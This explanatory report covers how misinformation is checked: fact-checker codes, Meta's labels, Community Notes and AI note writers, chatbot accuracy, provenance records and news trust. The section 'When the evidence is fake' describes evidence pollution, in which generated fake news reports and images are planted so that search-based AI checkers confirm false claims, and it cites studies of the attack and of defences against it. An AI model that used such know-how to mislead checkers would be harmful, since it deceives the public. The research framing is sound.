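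An applicant must be a legally registered organisation that exists to check facts and regularly publishes non-partisan reports. It cannot join if a state, party or politician controls its editorial work, but it may take money from them if the assessor finds a clear separation between the funding and the editing. Independent assessors check each applicant against 31 criteria, and IFCN's advisory board reviews their findings. The Spanish organisation Maldita.es reports that it has gone through this assessment every year since 2018.

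Signatories make five commitments, three of which contain the working rules described above on sources, methodology and corrections. The fourth is non-partisanship and fairness. A signatory must apply the same standard to equivalent claims regardless of who made them, and must not "unduly concentrate" on one side. It cannot support a party or candidate, or campaign on policy issues other than accuracy and transparency. Its staff cannot promote their views on issues it might check if doing so would make its work look biased.

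The fifth commitment is openness about money and control. Independent organisations must list every source that supplied at least 5% of the previous year's revenue, and fact-checking units inside media companies must state who owns them. All signatories must explain who has editorial control and publish the professional backgrounds of everyone who plays a significant part in the work.

Most of these rules concern procedure. An assessor can easily see whether an article names two sources, but would have to redo the investigation to know whether the verdict was right. The code makes it possible for assessors and anyone else to repeat the investigation. Eric Litke relied on the same idea in a 2024 opinion piece for Poynter, where he wrote that "everyone" should check the fact-checkers.

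### How Meta's programme gave verdicts their reach

On its own, a fact-check mostly reaches people who visit the fact-checker's website or search for the claim. Meta's programme, which Facebook started in 2016, attached verdicts directly to posts. Meta closed the programme in the United States in 2025 and is testing user-written notes as a replacement in 16 Latin American countries. Elsewhere, it still pays fact-checkers to take part.

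Meta's *How fact-checking works* describes the process. Software looks for suspicious posts, using signals such as users' reports and comments that express disbelief, and Meta may show these posts to fewer people until someone reviews them. Fact-checkers can also find posts themselves. They investigate independently of Meta and choose a rating, and Meta decides what happens to posts with that rating. The table combines the definitions in Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* with the consequences, some of which come from Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*.

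| Rating | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| False | A genuine photograph used as proof of an unrelated event | Warning label, far less distribution |
| Altered | A realistic AI picture of an event that never happened, with no clear AI label | Warning label, far less distribution |
| Partly False | A post that misstates how many people attended an event | Warning label, somewhat less distribution |
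| Missing Context | Selective statistics that imply a false conclusion | Label, usually no loss of distribution |
| Satire or True | A joke that some readers might take seriously, or an accurate post | No warning label, though Facebook attaches the fact-checker's article |

The fake picture of a flooded high street would fit Meta's "Altered" rating, and the old photograph of children in floodwater that users in Pakistan passed off as new would fit "False". Meta warns people before they share either picture and notifies those who already have. It also restricts accounts that repeatedly share false or altered content, and can stop them from earning money from their posts. Users can appeal, and they can have a rating removed if they correct the post, according to iMEdD Lab.

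Meta leaves most of these posts online. EDMO's *Top ten disinformation stories in the EU* describes one that said mammography was dangerous. The post collected thousands of likes and shares, but it carried a "partly false" label that linked to several fact-checks.

When a fact-checker rates a post, Meta's software finds identical and nearly identical posts and treats them the same way, which gives the programme its scale. In the second half of 2024, about 150,000 fact-checking articles led to labels and reduced distribution for 27 million items on Facebook in the EU, according to Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025). That is about 180 items per article, compared with about 23 on Instagram. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, puts the EU total for 2025 at over 49 million labelled items. He argues that this automatic matching is an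 important defence against AI-generated posts, because hundreds of pages may publish the same invented story. Meta's user-written notes have to go through the whole process again for each copy, and they do not reduce a post's distribution.

But matching works less well when the copies differ. Meta generally does not label a post that merely makes a similar claim, because a small change in wording can make a false statement true. Someone with an image generator can make fifty different pictures of the flooded high street almost as easily as one. The same article would debunk them all, but the software might not recognise them as copies, and fact-checkers would then have to find and rate each one.

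The programme also does little about false claims by powerful people when they are quoted accurately. Meta designed it mainly for viral hoaxes, and the "Missing Context" rating excludes clips of politicians' authentic speech. To counter these claims, fact-checkers depend much more on their own audiences and on journalists who use their work.

### Checking synthetic media

AI-generated falsehoods made up only a small percentage of the claims that European fact-checkers investigated in mid-2024, according to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *How to spot and understand AI-generated or digitally altered content* (2024). The network reported that material altered by other digital means was more common, though most of its members expected both to become more important.

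In IFCN's survey for 2025, 49.6% of organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge to their work, 42.3% called them a moderate challenge, and 7.3% called them a minor challenge or none. These figures don't measure what share of claims now involve AI, because one convincing video can take up more of a fact-checker's time than ten old photographs with false captions.

Fact-checkers use AI themselves, mostly for research and translation. Only 5.1% of organisations used no AI tools in 2025, down from 20% a year earlier. But the share of organisations expecting AI to take the leading role in their work within three years fell from 12.9% to 5.8%. EDMO's *Part of the problem and part of the solution* argues that people need to stay involved for verdicts to be accurate.

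Hungary's April 2026 election shows how fact-checkers decide which synthetic media to investigate. A Lakmusz journalist told the BBC that generative AI was "omnipresent" in the campaign, according to Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary's upcoming election* (2026). Most of it came from Fidesz and its allies, who labelled only some of it as AI. One video showed the execution of a Hungarian soldier whose daughter was waiting for him at home. In another, the president of the European Commission telephoned the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and ordered him to send money to Ukraine.

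Lakmusz decided not to fact-check either video because it thought most viewers would recognise them as AI. It concentrated on more deceptive material, such as the doctored quotations and Ripost's photo of the arrested bank officers. Fidesz's campaign director had also posted a realistic AI video of Magyar saying things about pensions that he had never said. In several cases, AI supplemented an older method of deception. For example, one generated video showed Magyar and Ruszin-Szendi forcing a young man into the army, and included the real but misleading clip about military service.

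Lakmusz saved time by leaving the obvious fakes alone, but it may have underestimated them. Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that, in a telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarians shortly before the vote, 52% of those who had seen deepfake videos said they had been unsure whether a video was authentic. They also found that 37% had at some point believed that manipulated content was real. The survey did not ask about the two videos that Lakmusz left unchecked, so it does not show whether that decision was right. Experts whom Lakmusz cites also warn that such videos can affect viewers emotionally even when they know the videos are fake.

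Some fakes may be intended for fact-checkers. Researchers linked a bot network called Matryoshka to English-language posts about Hungary, with videos that carried the logos of reputable news organisations. The stories attracted little attention in Hungary, but suspicious email accounts sent many of the posts to the fact-checker Lakmusz, which suspected that the senders wanted the publicity a debunking would bring. A fact-checker that debunked every fake it received would give such senders that publicity.

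Fidesz lost the election. Krekó and colleagues suggest several reasons why its AI campaign had limited success, including public dislike of AI in politics, advance warnings about manipulation, a growing independent press and an opponent whom voters trusted more than the prime minister. Given these other explanations, the result is weak evidence that the fact-checks changed votes.

### Do fact-checkers choose their targets fairly?

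Critics say that fact-checkers choose their targets with a political bias, usually against the right. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave bias as a reason for ending its American fact-checking programme. *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, replied at the network's 2026 conference that critics had accused fact-checkers of bias despite their efforts to be fair. Those efforts may well be sincere, but fact-checkers can still be biased despite them.

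Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the political scientist Eric Ostermeier. In *Selection Bias?* (2011), he counted PolitiFact's ratings of American politicians over 13 months. PolitiFact had checked 191 statements by Republicans and 179 by Democrats, but it gave one of its two worst ratings to 39% of the Republican statements and 12% of the Democratic ones.

The gap could mean that Republican politicians said more false things in those months, that PolitiFact rated them more harshly, or that it looked harder for their mistakes. Accurate verdicts would not rule out the last explanation. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 checkable claims, 100 of them false. A fact-checker picks 100 claims at random from one party and finds that about 10 are false. From the other party, it picks 100 claims that sound wrong and finds that 40 are false. All 200 verdicts are correct, but the totals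 make the second party look four times as dishonest as the first.

The fact-checkers' best reply is that, under the code, they are supposed to choose claims mainly by reach and importance, not to measure each party's honesty. This will produce unequal totals if one side spreads more falsehoods or has a larger audience. Lakmusz checked both main parties in Hungary and found, for instance, that Tisza's programme misused statistics to suggest some prices had risen 15- to 24-fold since 2010. But it concluded that the governing party and its allies were the dominant source of disinformation. Giving the two parties equal numbers of bad ratings would have hidden that difference.

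Leaving users to choose which claims to correct can also leave important falsehoods unanswered. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (2026) found user-written notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under its American programme, so users may be correcting different claims. Holan worries that the most important and polarising claims are going without notes.

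The objection is strongest against scorecards that add up a politician's or party's ratings. It is weakest against a single verdict, which readers can check for themselves, and it has little force against hoaxes like the flood picture, which have no obvious link to a party. Fact-checking organisations do a lot of work on non-political falsehoods. In IFCN's survey, 24.1% dealt mostly with these, and 56.9% split their time about equally between political and non-political ones.

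But biased selection does more damage when a platform acts on the verdicts. If fact-checkers investigated one side's posts more thoroughly, that side would lose more of its audience on Facebook even if every rating was right. The code only partly guards against this. It does not define undue concentration. Signatories must explain how they select claims, but they don't have to publish the ones they considered and dropped, so outsiders see only the claims they chose. Fact-checkers could test themselves for bias by occasionally checking a random sample of claims from each party's speeches, though they would spend much of that time confirming statements that nobody had doubted.

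## The case that crowds, AI checkers and provenance records will displace both

Publishers and fact-checkers rely on trained staff, so they can examine only a small part of what circulates. Some people expect cheaper methods to replace them. Volunteers could attach a correction to the flood picture within hours, a chatbot could answer anyone who doubted it within a minute, and genuine photographs could carry proof of where they came from. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, an AI agent investigated a news article for about 18 US cents, less than the cost of a minute of a human checker's time.

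But these methods take the least work when someone else has already gathered the evidence. A volunteer who corrects the flood picture in five minutes may be linking to a local newspaper whose reporter walked down the street and found it dry. So it matters where each method gets its evidence, as well as how fast and accurate it is.

### How crowd notes work

On X, volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X calls this system Community Notes and began testing it in 2021. YouTube and TikTok have tried similar systems, and Meta is using one in place of its American fact-checkers.

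If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appeared. Its ranking algorithm instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the central formula, which predicts each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings. A note generally needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a slant of less than 0.5 in either direction.

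Suppose that *μ* and *i*ᵤ add up to 0.3 for every rater, viewpoints are either −1 or +1, and ratings are 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". If both camps find a note helpful, its slant is 0 and its score is 0.7, so it passes. If only the +1 camp finds it helpful, a score of 0.2 and a slant of 0.5 fit the ratings exactly (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents), and the note fails. Ninety more supporters from the same camp would not change this, because the formula already predicts their approval.

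The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings that showed no helpfulness. Suppose raters' support for a note averages 0.6 after the formula has adjusted for their generosity and viewpoints. By Laprevotte's equation, the note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, or 36 if the average is 0.5.

This makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met all the other main conditions. A third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44.3% got no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

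### Coverage, delay and effect

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to figures that Laprevotte cites. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading health post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. It also found that 87.9% of these health notes never got enough votes for a verdict.

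Many misleading posts never get a note. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at 29,294 posts from early 2026 that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. By October, only 3.3% displayed a note. Some of the rest needed no correction, but even among posts that Grok called false, only 7.0% displayed a note.

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023. It compared each post that received a note with a weighted average of posts that had spread similarly but whose proposed notes never appeared. A note cut later reposts by 46.1% and later views by 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of reposts happened before the note appeared, so even a note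 that stopped all further sharing would have prevented only a quarter.

Users don't seem to post misleading content less often after a note corrects them, either (*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, 2026).

Crowd notes are also no help to someone whose genuine photograph of a flood is being dismissed as AI. X lets volunteers write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, but its rules keep those notes off the post. Wack and Warren found 2,981 such notes on the posts in their sample, none of which were displayed. By contrast, 51.4% of Grok's clear verdicts on posts that users had questioned were "true". Professional fact-checkers, like crowd notes, offer little help here, since only about 8% of the verdicts in a large collection that Wack and Warren analysed were "true".

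### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose Community Notes, which human volunteers then rate as usual. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X's owner, describe the results in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They built the largest of these programs, the Community Writer, which picks out posts that users have questioned, searches for evidence, drafts a note and discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. It also deletes published proposals if the first few ratings are poor.

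In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. The number of displayed notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Much of this was new coverage, since no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that had one displayed.

An independent test suggests that the AI notes are good. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all found the AI notes more helpful on average. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13% against 18%), largely because the program had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes arrived later and received fewer ratings. The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts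 about AI-generated content, which would include the flood picture.

AI can write far more notes than volunteers are willing to rate. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. The revisions made the notes better, but only 1.8% were displayed, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median revised note had five raters.

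Relying on raters is risky for accuracy too. Miller and colleagues trained the Community Writer on what raters had found helpful, which is a good proxy for accuracy only if raters check the claims. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters' reluctance to make an effort could undermine the programme. The record so far is encouraging, at least in medicine. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

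### Where the crowd gets its facts

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren et al., 2025) classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes. At least 5% of all the notes cited a professional fact-checker, compared with 7% of those rated helpful and 1% of those rated unhelpful. Notes on posts tied to a conspiracy theory or a wider false narrative were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources.

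Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on fact-checkers. That seems too strong for a figure of 7%, although 7% is a minimum, because a volunteer can read a fact-check and then link only to the official record it cites. Notes depend more clearly on publishers. An earlier study they mention found that 55% of the links in notes went to news sites and only 1.2% to fact-checkers. The crowd would therefore lose its main source of evidence if newspapers stopped reporting. Most notes could still cite the same kinds of sources without fact-checkers, though notes on the hardest claims would suffer.

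### How accurate are AI checkers?

Chatbots can check a post without waiting for raters. Between February and September 2025, X users asked Grok and Perplexity, an AI search service, for more than 1.5 million fact-checks in English, according to a count that Wack and Warren cite. In their own sample, Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. But these replies often reach few people, while everyone who sees a post can see its note.

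Accuracy depends heavily on whether the model can search the web. In *CommunityFact* (2026), Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues tested models on political and financial claims in five languages, taken from posts with helpful notes. The scores below weight true and false claims equally, and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 78.1 |
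| GPT-5 nano | 38.1 | 75.6 |

Even a perfect checker might have scored below 100, because the answers came from the notes, and human reviewers agreed with only about 90% of them. Stronger models do better on some tasks. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a combination of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, that scored 96.2% on practice data for a competition in checking scientific claims.

Comparisons with professionals are less clear, because professionals often disagree. In a study that Wack and Warren describe, three fact-checkers rated 188 posts. The older Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, so by that measure Grok-3 was about as good as another professional. Grok's replies may be harder to check, though. Only 30.4% of those that Wack and Warren analysed named a source or gave a link, whereas IFCN's code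 requires fact-checkers to identify their sources.

### An early experiment on readers

An accurate checker is useful only if its answers help people. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this with ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's checks, some could click to see those checks, and some saw checks by humans.

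ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three as true and four as false, and giving uncertain answers on 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured *discernment*, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's checks made no significant difference, whether people had to see them or could choose to. But when ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points, and when ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9 points.

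The human checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT seldom confirmed. So the experiment is weak evidence about current models that can search for recent news. It still gives a reason to worry about those models' remaining errors, because people who trust a checker may follow it when it is wrong.

### When the evidence is fake

The accuracy of AI checkers with web access depends on the evidence they find. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine models on four sets of claims. The models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence already marked as relevant than with the evidence they had retrieved. On social media claims about climate change, two versions of Llama 3.1, an older language model, were less accurate with scientific abstracts from a simple keyword search than with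 no evidence.

Someone who wanted people to believe in the flood could supply bad evidence on purpose. Besides the picture, they could generate a dozen local news reports, a statement from the mayor and photographs of the same street from other angles, and a chatbot that searched for confirmation would find them.

Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection*, tested a version of this attack on programs that check whether a photograph belongs with its caption. They used GPT-4 and an image generator to make text and pictures related to each claim, then mixed these with genuine search results. The programs' performance fell by more than nine percentage points, and two remedies recovered some of the loss. One ranked written evidence by how well it matched the photograph, and pictures by how well they matched the caption,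 while the other compared the photograph with the most relevant written evidence.

The programs in that test are older than the best current models, which may resist this kind of attack better. But neither remedy establishes whether a news report is real, and a careful forger can make the text and pictures match. A human fact-checker can call the town hall, but an AI checker that works only from the web has to decide which sites to believe. This is source-level vetting, and the obvious sites to prefer are those whose publishers check what they print. Singh and colleagues found that models improved when given the links that volunteers had cited in helpful notes. AI checkers may therefore replace much of the work of fact-checking while depending even more on careful publishers.

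### What a provenance record proves

A provenance record can show where a picture came from without anyone investigating it. The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. For a photograph, it works roughly as follows:

1. The camera calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
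2. It combines the hash with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs them with a secret digital key. Nobody without that key can produce the same signature.
3. If an editor crops the picture, the editing software adds a signed entry recording the change.
4. A reader's software recalculates the hash and uses a matching public key to check the signature. It then looks at the signer's digital certificate to see whether a recognised authority issued it.

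If someone secretly edits the picture to add water to the street, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If they delete the record instead, the picture looks like any other unsigned file.

Adoption of provenance records is still patchy. In 2023 Leica began selling a camera with the technology built in, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. Some AI companies attach records to the images their tools make. But many cameras and phones still produce unsigned pictures, and social media platforms often strip the data when users upload a file. A missing record is therefore almost no evidence that a picture is fake. A picture desk that accepted only signed photographs would reject most residents' genuine pictures of a flood.

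A valid signature can also mislead. Someone could photograph the fake flood on a large screen with a signing camera, which would correctly record that it took the picture. Cameras have security flaws, too. Nikon suspended its signing service in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an AI-generated image. Even a secure record does not show that the caption is accurate, although the recorded date would help expose an old photograph passed off as new.

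Provenance records are most useful when readers already trust the signer. A forger who copies a newspaper's logo onto a fake flood picture still cannot copy its signature, so readers could recognise the paper's real photographs anywhere that kept the record intact. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of relying on trusted publishers, but readers would need those publishers just as much. The signature shows only that the newspaper released the picture, and readers still depend on its staff to check the caption.

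### Betting on accuracy

Another proposal is to make authors risk money on what they publish. In *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025), Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues suggest that an author could deposit a "veracity bond" with an article. Anyone who thought the article was false could challenge it by depositing the same amount. An odd-numbered jury would examine the evidence and vote, and the loser's deposit would go to the winner and the jurors. If nobody challenged the article successfully, the author would get the bond back.

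A bond strengthens the incentive to check. In the reputation model, the publisher in the starting case turns down savings of up to 18. If it also had a one-in-five chance of losing a bond of 50, that limit would rise to 28. The scheme could help honest newcomers most. With the same bond, a new website with no reputation to lose would turn down savings of up to 10, so readers would have some reason to believe it from the start.

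But the incentive still depends on detection. An author who expects no challenge can put up a large bond for a false story and get it all back, having gained credibility in the meantime. A wealthy propagandist might even treat a lost bond as an advertising cost. Jurors could also conspire. Barbosa and colleagues show that the chance of conspirators forming a majority is at most

exp[−2*n*(½ − *p*)²],

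where *n* is the size of the jury and *p* is the conspirators' share of the pool, if that share is below half. If 30% of the pool are conspirators, a jury of 101 keeps the chance below 0.04%, but for a jury of 11 the formula guarantees only that it is below about 41%. Large juries are safer, but paying 101 people to examine one disputed picture would hardly be cheap.

Barbosa and colleagues call their work exploratory and report no trial with real users. Jurors would also need evidence. Provenance records could show them where a picture came from, but the challenger would still have to prove that the street was dry, most easily with a local newspaper's report or a fact-check.

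## Whether readers turn to trusted publishers when fakes multiply

Careful newspapers can keep supplying evidence to volunteers, AI checkers and jurors only if enough people read and pay for them. A rise in AI fakes could help or hurt these newspapers. Readers who can no longer trust what they see might stay with a newspaper that checks its pictures, or they might give up on news altogether.

### A quiz about AI pictures

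The best evidence comes from readers of *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a centre-left German daily with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. According to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, the economist Filipe Campante suspected that trustworthiness would become more valuable as it became scarcer. Campante, Durante and colleagues tested this on SZ's readers in February and March 2025 and described the test in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, a set of slides from July 2026.

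The researchers invited people by email and through a pop-up window on the newspaper's website, and 17,199 took part. All but 1,004 were already subscribers. Each person got one of two quizzes at random. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked whether the left one, the right one, both or neither came from AI. The comparison quiz showed three pairs of real pictures, including the originals that the researchers had altered to make the fakes, and asked which countries the pictures came from. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at similar pictures for the same newspaper, so any later difference between them should come from the questions about AI.

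Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The comparison group got 88.4% of its questions right. About 2% of the AI group answered all three questions correctly, compared with 71% of the comparison group.

Afterwards the AI group was more worried about disinformation, by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 6, or 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person). The average was already 5.6, so there was little room to rise. The group also had slightly less trust in all six outlets and platforms in the survey, including SZ. The comparison group's average trust in SZ was 2.91 out of 3, and the AI quiz lowered trust in SZ by about 0.02.

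The overall fall in trust was small, at 0.05 standard deviations in the slides and 0.1 in the abstract of an earlier version (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025). Both figures probably describe the same answers. Trust in each outlet fell by about 0.06 standard deviations on average. But a reader's average rating of all six outlets varies less from person to person than a rating of one outlet does, so the same fall equals about 0.09 standard deviations of the average rating.

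### What the readers did next

For about 6,000 participants, the researchers could match quiz answers with visits and subscriptions. In the first three days, the AI group made 2.5% more visits a day to SZ than the comparison group, or about a third of an extra visit per reader over the three days. The difference then shrank, and from the sixth day it was too small to distinguish from chance. The extra visits seem to have gone to politics and economics, with no increase for sport. Readers did not click on more articles about AI, so curiosity about the technology probably doesn't explain the increase.

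The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, retention was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group, which Campante and colleagues also describe as a drop of about a third in cancellations. The second figure sounds much larger because only about 3.5% of these subscribers cancelled within five months, so a small change in retention is a large proportional change in cancellations. With roughly 3,000 subscribers in each group, the difference is about 35 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. The 2025 abstract gives the increase as "1.1%" instead of 1.1 percentage points, which makes almost no difference when retention is above 96%.

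If the four-minute quiz had the same effect on all 285,000 online subscribers, about 3,100 more of them would still be paying after five months. The researchers estimate that keeping them would bring in €456,000 a year. The quiz seems to have made a few subscribers less likely to leave, but it did not change how much readers said they were willing to pay for news, so it gives SZ no obvious reason to raise its price.

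### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues use a model to explain why people would read a newspaper more after coming to trust it slightly less. In the model, each outlet's reports have a *variance*, which measures how widely they scatter around the truth. Readers want accurate reports, so demand for an outlet falls as its variance rises. Generative AI adds the same amount of variance, Δ, to every outlet. A trustworthy outlet can cancel a share α of the increase, for example by examining pictures before it prints them, so its variance rises by only (1 − α)Δ.

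Suppose a newspaper's reports start with a variance of 1 and an unknown website's with a variance of 2. The statistically best way to combine two independent reports is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance, so a reader of both should give the newspaper two-thirds of the weight. AI then adds 4 to each variance, and the newspaper removes some of the variance added to its own reports.

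| Case | Newspaper's variance | Website's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Newspaper cancels three-quarters | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| Newspaper cancels one-quarter | 4 | 6 | 60% |

In the second row, the newspaper is less accurate than it used to be, so readers are right to trust it less, but they should still rely on it more than before because the website has got much worse. In the third row, the newspaper is still the better source, but readers should rely on it less than before because AI has removed much of its advantage. With these numbers, the newspaper gains only if it cancels more than half of the added variance. In the researchers' model too, only outlets that are trustworthy enough benefit from misinformation.

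In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on cancelling the noise. Better outlets spend more, and usually increase their spending as misinformation grows. They can also charge higher prices, which would raise the profit margin that keeps publishers honest in the reputation model.

The weights in the example always add up to 100%, so the example leaves out people who give up on news. But even someone who combines both sources perfectly is less well informed than before, and may decide that following the news is no longer worth the time. The reasoning also assumes that readers know which outlet is cancelling the noise. People who wrongly believe that a careless outlet checks its pictures would turn to that one.

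### From a quiz to real fakes

In *AI increases misinformation and the value of trusted news*, Price (2025) wrote for a publishers' trade body that AI misinformation "can deepen engagement and loyalty to trusted news brands". The experiment supports this for people who have already chosen SZ. Their trust in it was near the top of the scale, and nearly all were paying for it. The experiment is much weaker evidence that fakes would bring in new readers, and a publisher with few loyal readers can't survive just by keeping the ones it has.

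Even among SZ's readers, the extra visits came mostly from heavy readers. The preregistered plan for the trial in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025) included a comparison of heavy and light readers, but no prediction about which group would respond more. Heavy readers averaged 11.5 visits a day, and the quiz added about a quarter of a visit. Light readers visited about once every three days and showed no increase, but their data are too noisy to rule out a rise or a fall of about a fifth.

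The quiz also differed from a real increase in fakes. It changed readers' beliefs about fakes without changing how many they saw. The warning came from the newspaper that stood to benefit, on its own quiz page. The fake picture of a flooded high street would reach readers in a social media feed, without a warning, and those it fooled would have no new reason to visit SZ. The effects were larger among people who found the quiz hard, which suggests that readers have to notice how bad they are at spotting fakes before they respond. But the researchers point out that these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

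The worry does not seem to have lasted either. A follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust. Its estimate for concern was precise enough to rule out an effect even half as large as the original one. Perhaps a brief scare was enough to get some subscribers past the point at which they would have cancelled. Or people may need regular reminders, in which case fakes in circulation might have more effect than a single quiz, if readers find out about them.

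A second trial could help to settle this. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to divide about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three equal groups. The first would get an email with an article on spotting deepfake videos and a quiz, the second an email with an unrelated article, and the third no email. The registry lists the trial as completed in October 2025, but the researchers have posted no results there, and the July 2026 slides do not mention it. Even this trial would provide little evidence about attracting new readers, because everyone in it already subscribed.

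Other experiments are less encouraging. The 2025 study *Echoes of Doubt* tested the effect of teaching people about generative AI without linking the lesson to a trusted newspaper. It found that the information made news less believable. This harms careful publishers because some of the doubt falls on true reports.

Readers may not notice careful work. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI image. Some photographs carried a credit, and some AI images carried a label. On average, the choice of picture made little difference to whether people wanted the outlet's newsletter, and many could not remember afterwards where the picture had come from. An outlet that pays for real photographs therefore can't count on readers to reward it.

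### Where people go when they have doubts

Surveys can cover a broader group than one newspaper's subscribers. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings* (2025) asked people in 48 countries and territories where they would check news they suspected was false. Respondents could give more than one answer.

| Where they would check | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A news outlet they trust | 38% |
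| An official source, such as a government website | 35% |
| A search engine | 33% |
| A fact-checker | 25% |
| Social media | 14% |

Trusted news outlets were the most common choice, but only 38% of people named them. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that 26% of those who would use a search engine, and 30% of those who would use social media or video sites, would look there for traditional news outlets or journalists. Including them raises the share who would rely on publishers to 43%, but these are people who already suspect something. SZ's readers could hardly tell AI pictures from real ones, so many people would presumably not suspect the flood picture in the first place.

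The answers also describe what people think they would do, and most people probably overestimate how often they check anything. The answers are more useful for comparing groups. Adults under 35 name news outlets and fact-checkers about as often as older people do, but are much more likely to also name other users' comments, social media and AI chatbots. People with little formal education are less likely to name news outlets, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers, and more likely to say they don't know where to look.

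Trusted publishers may be least likely to reach people with no interest in politics. One respondent in five could not say where they stood politically, more than the share who placed themselves on the left or on the right. In this group, 29% did not know how they would check a doubtful story, more than twice the rate for the whole sample. Telling them to rely on trusted newspapers would do little good, because many have no newspaper they trust.

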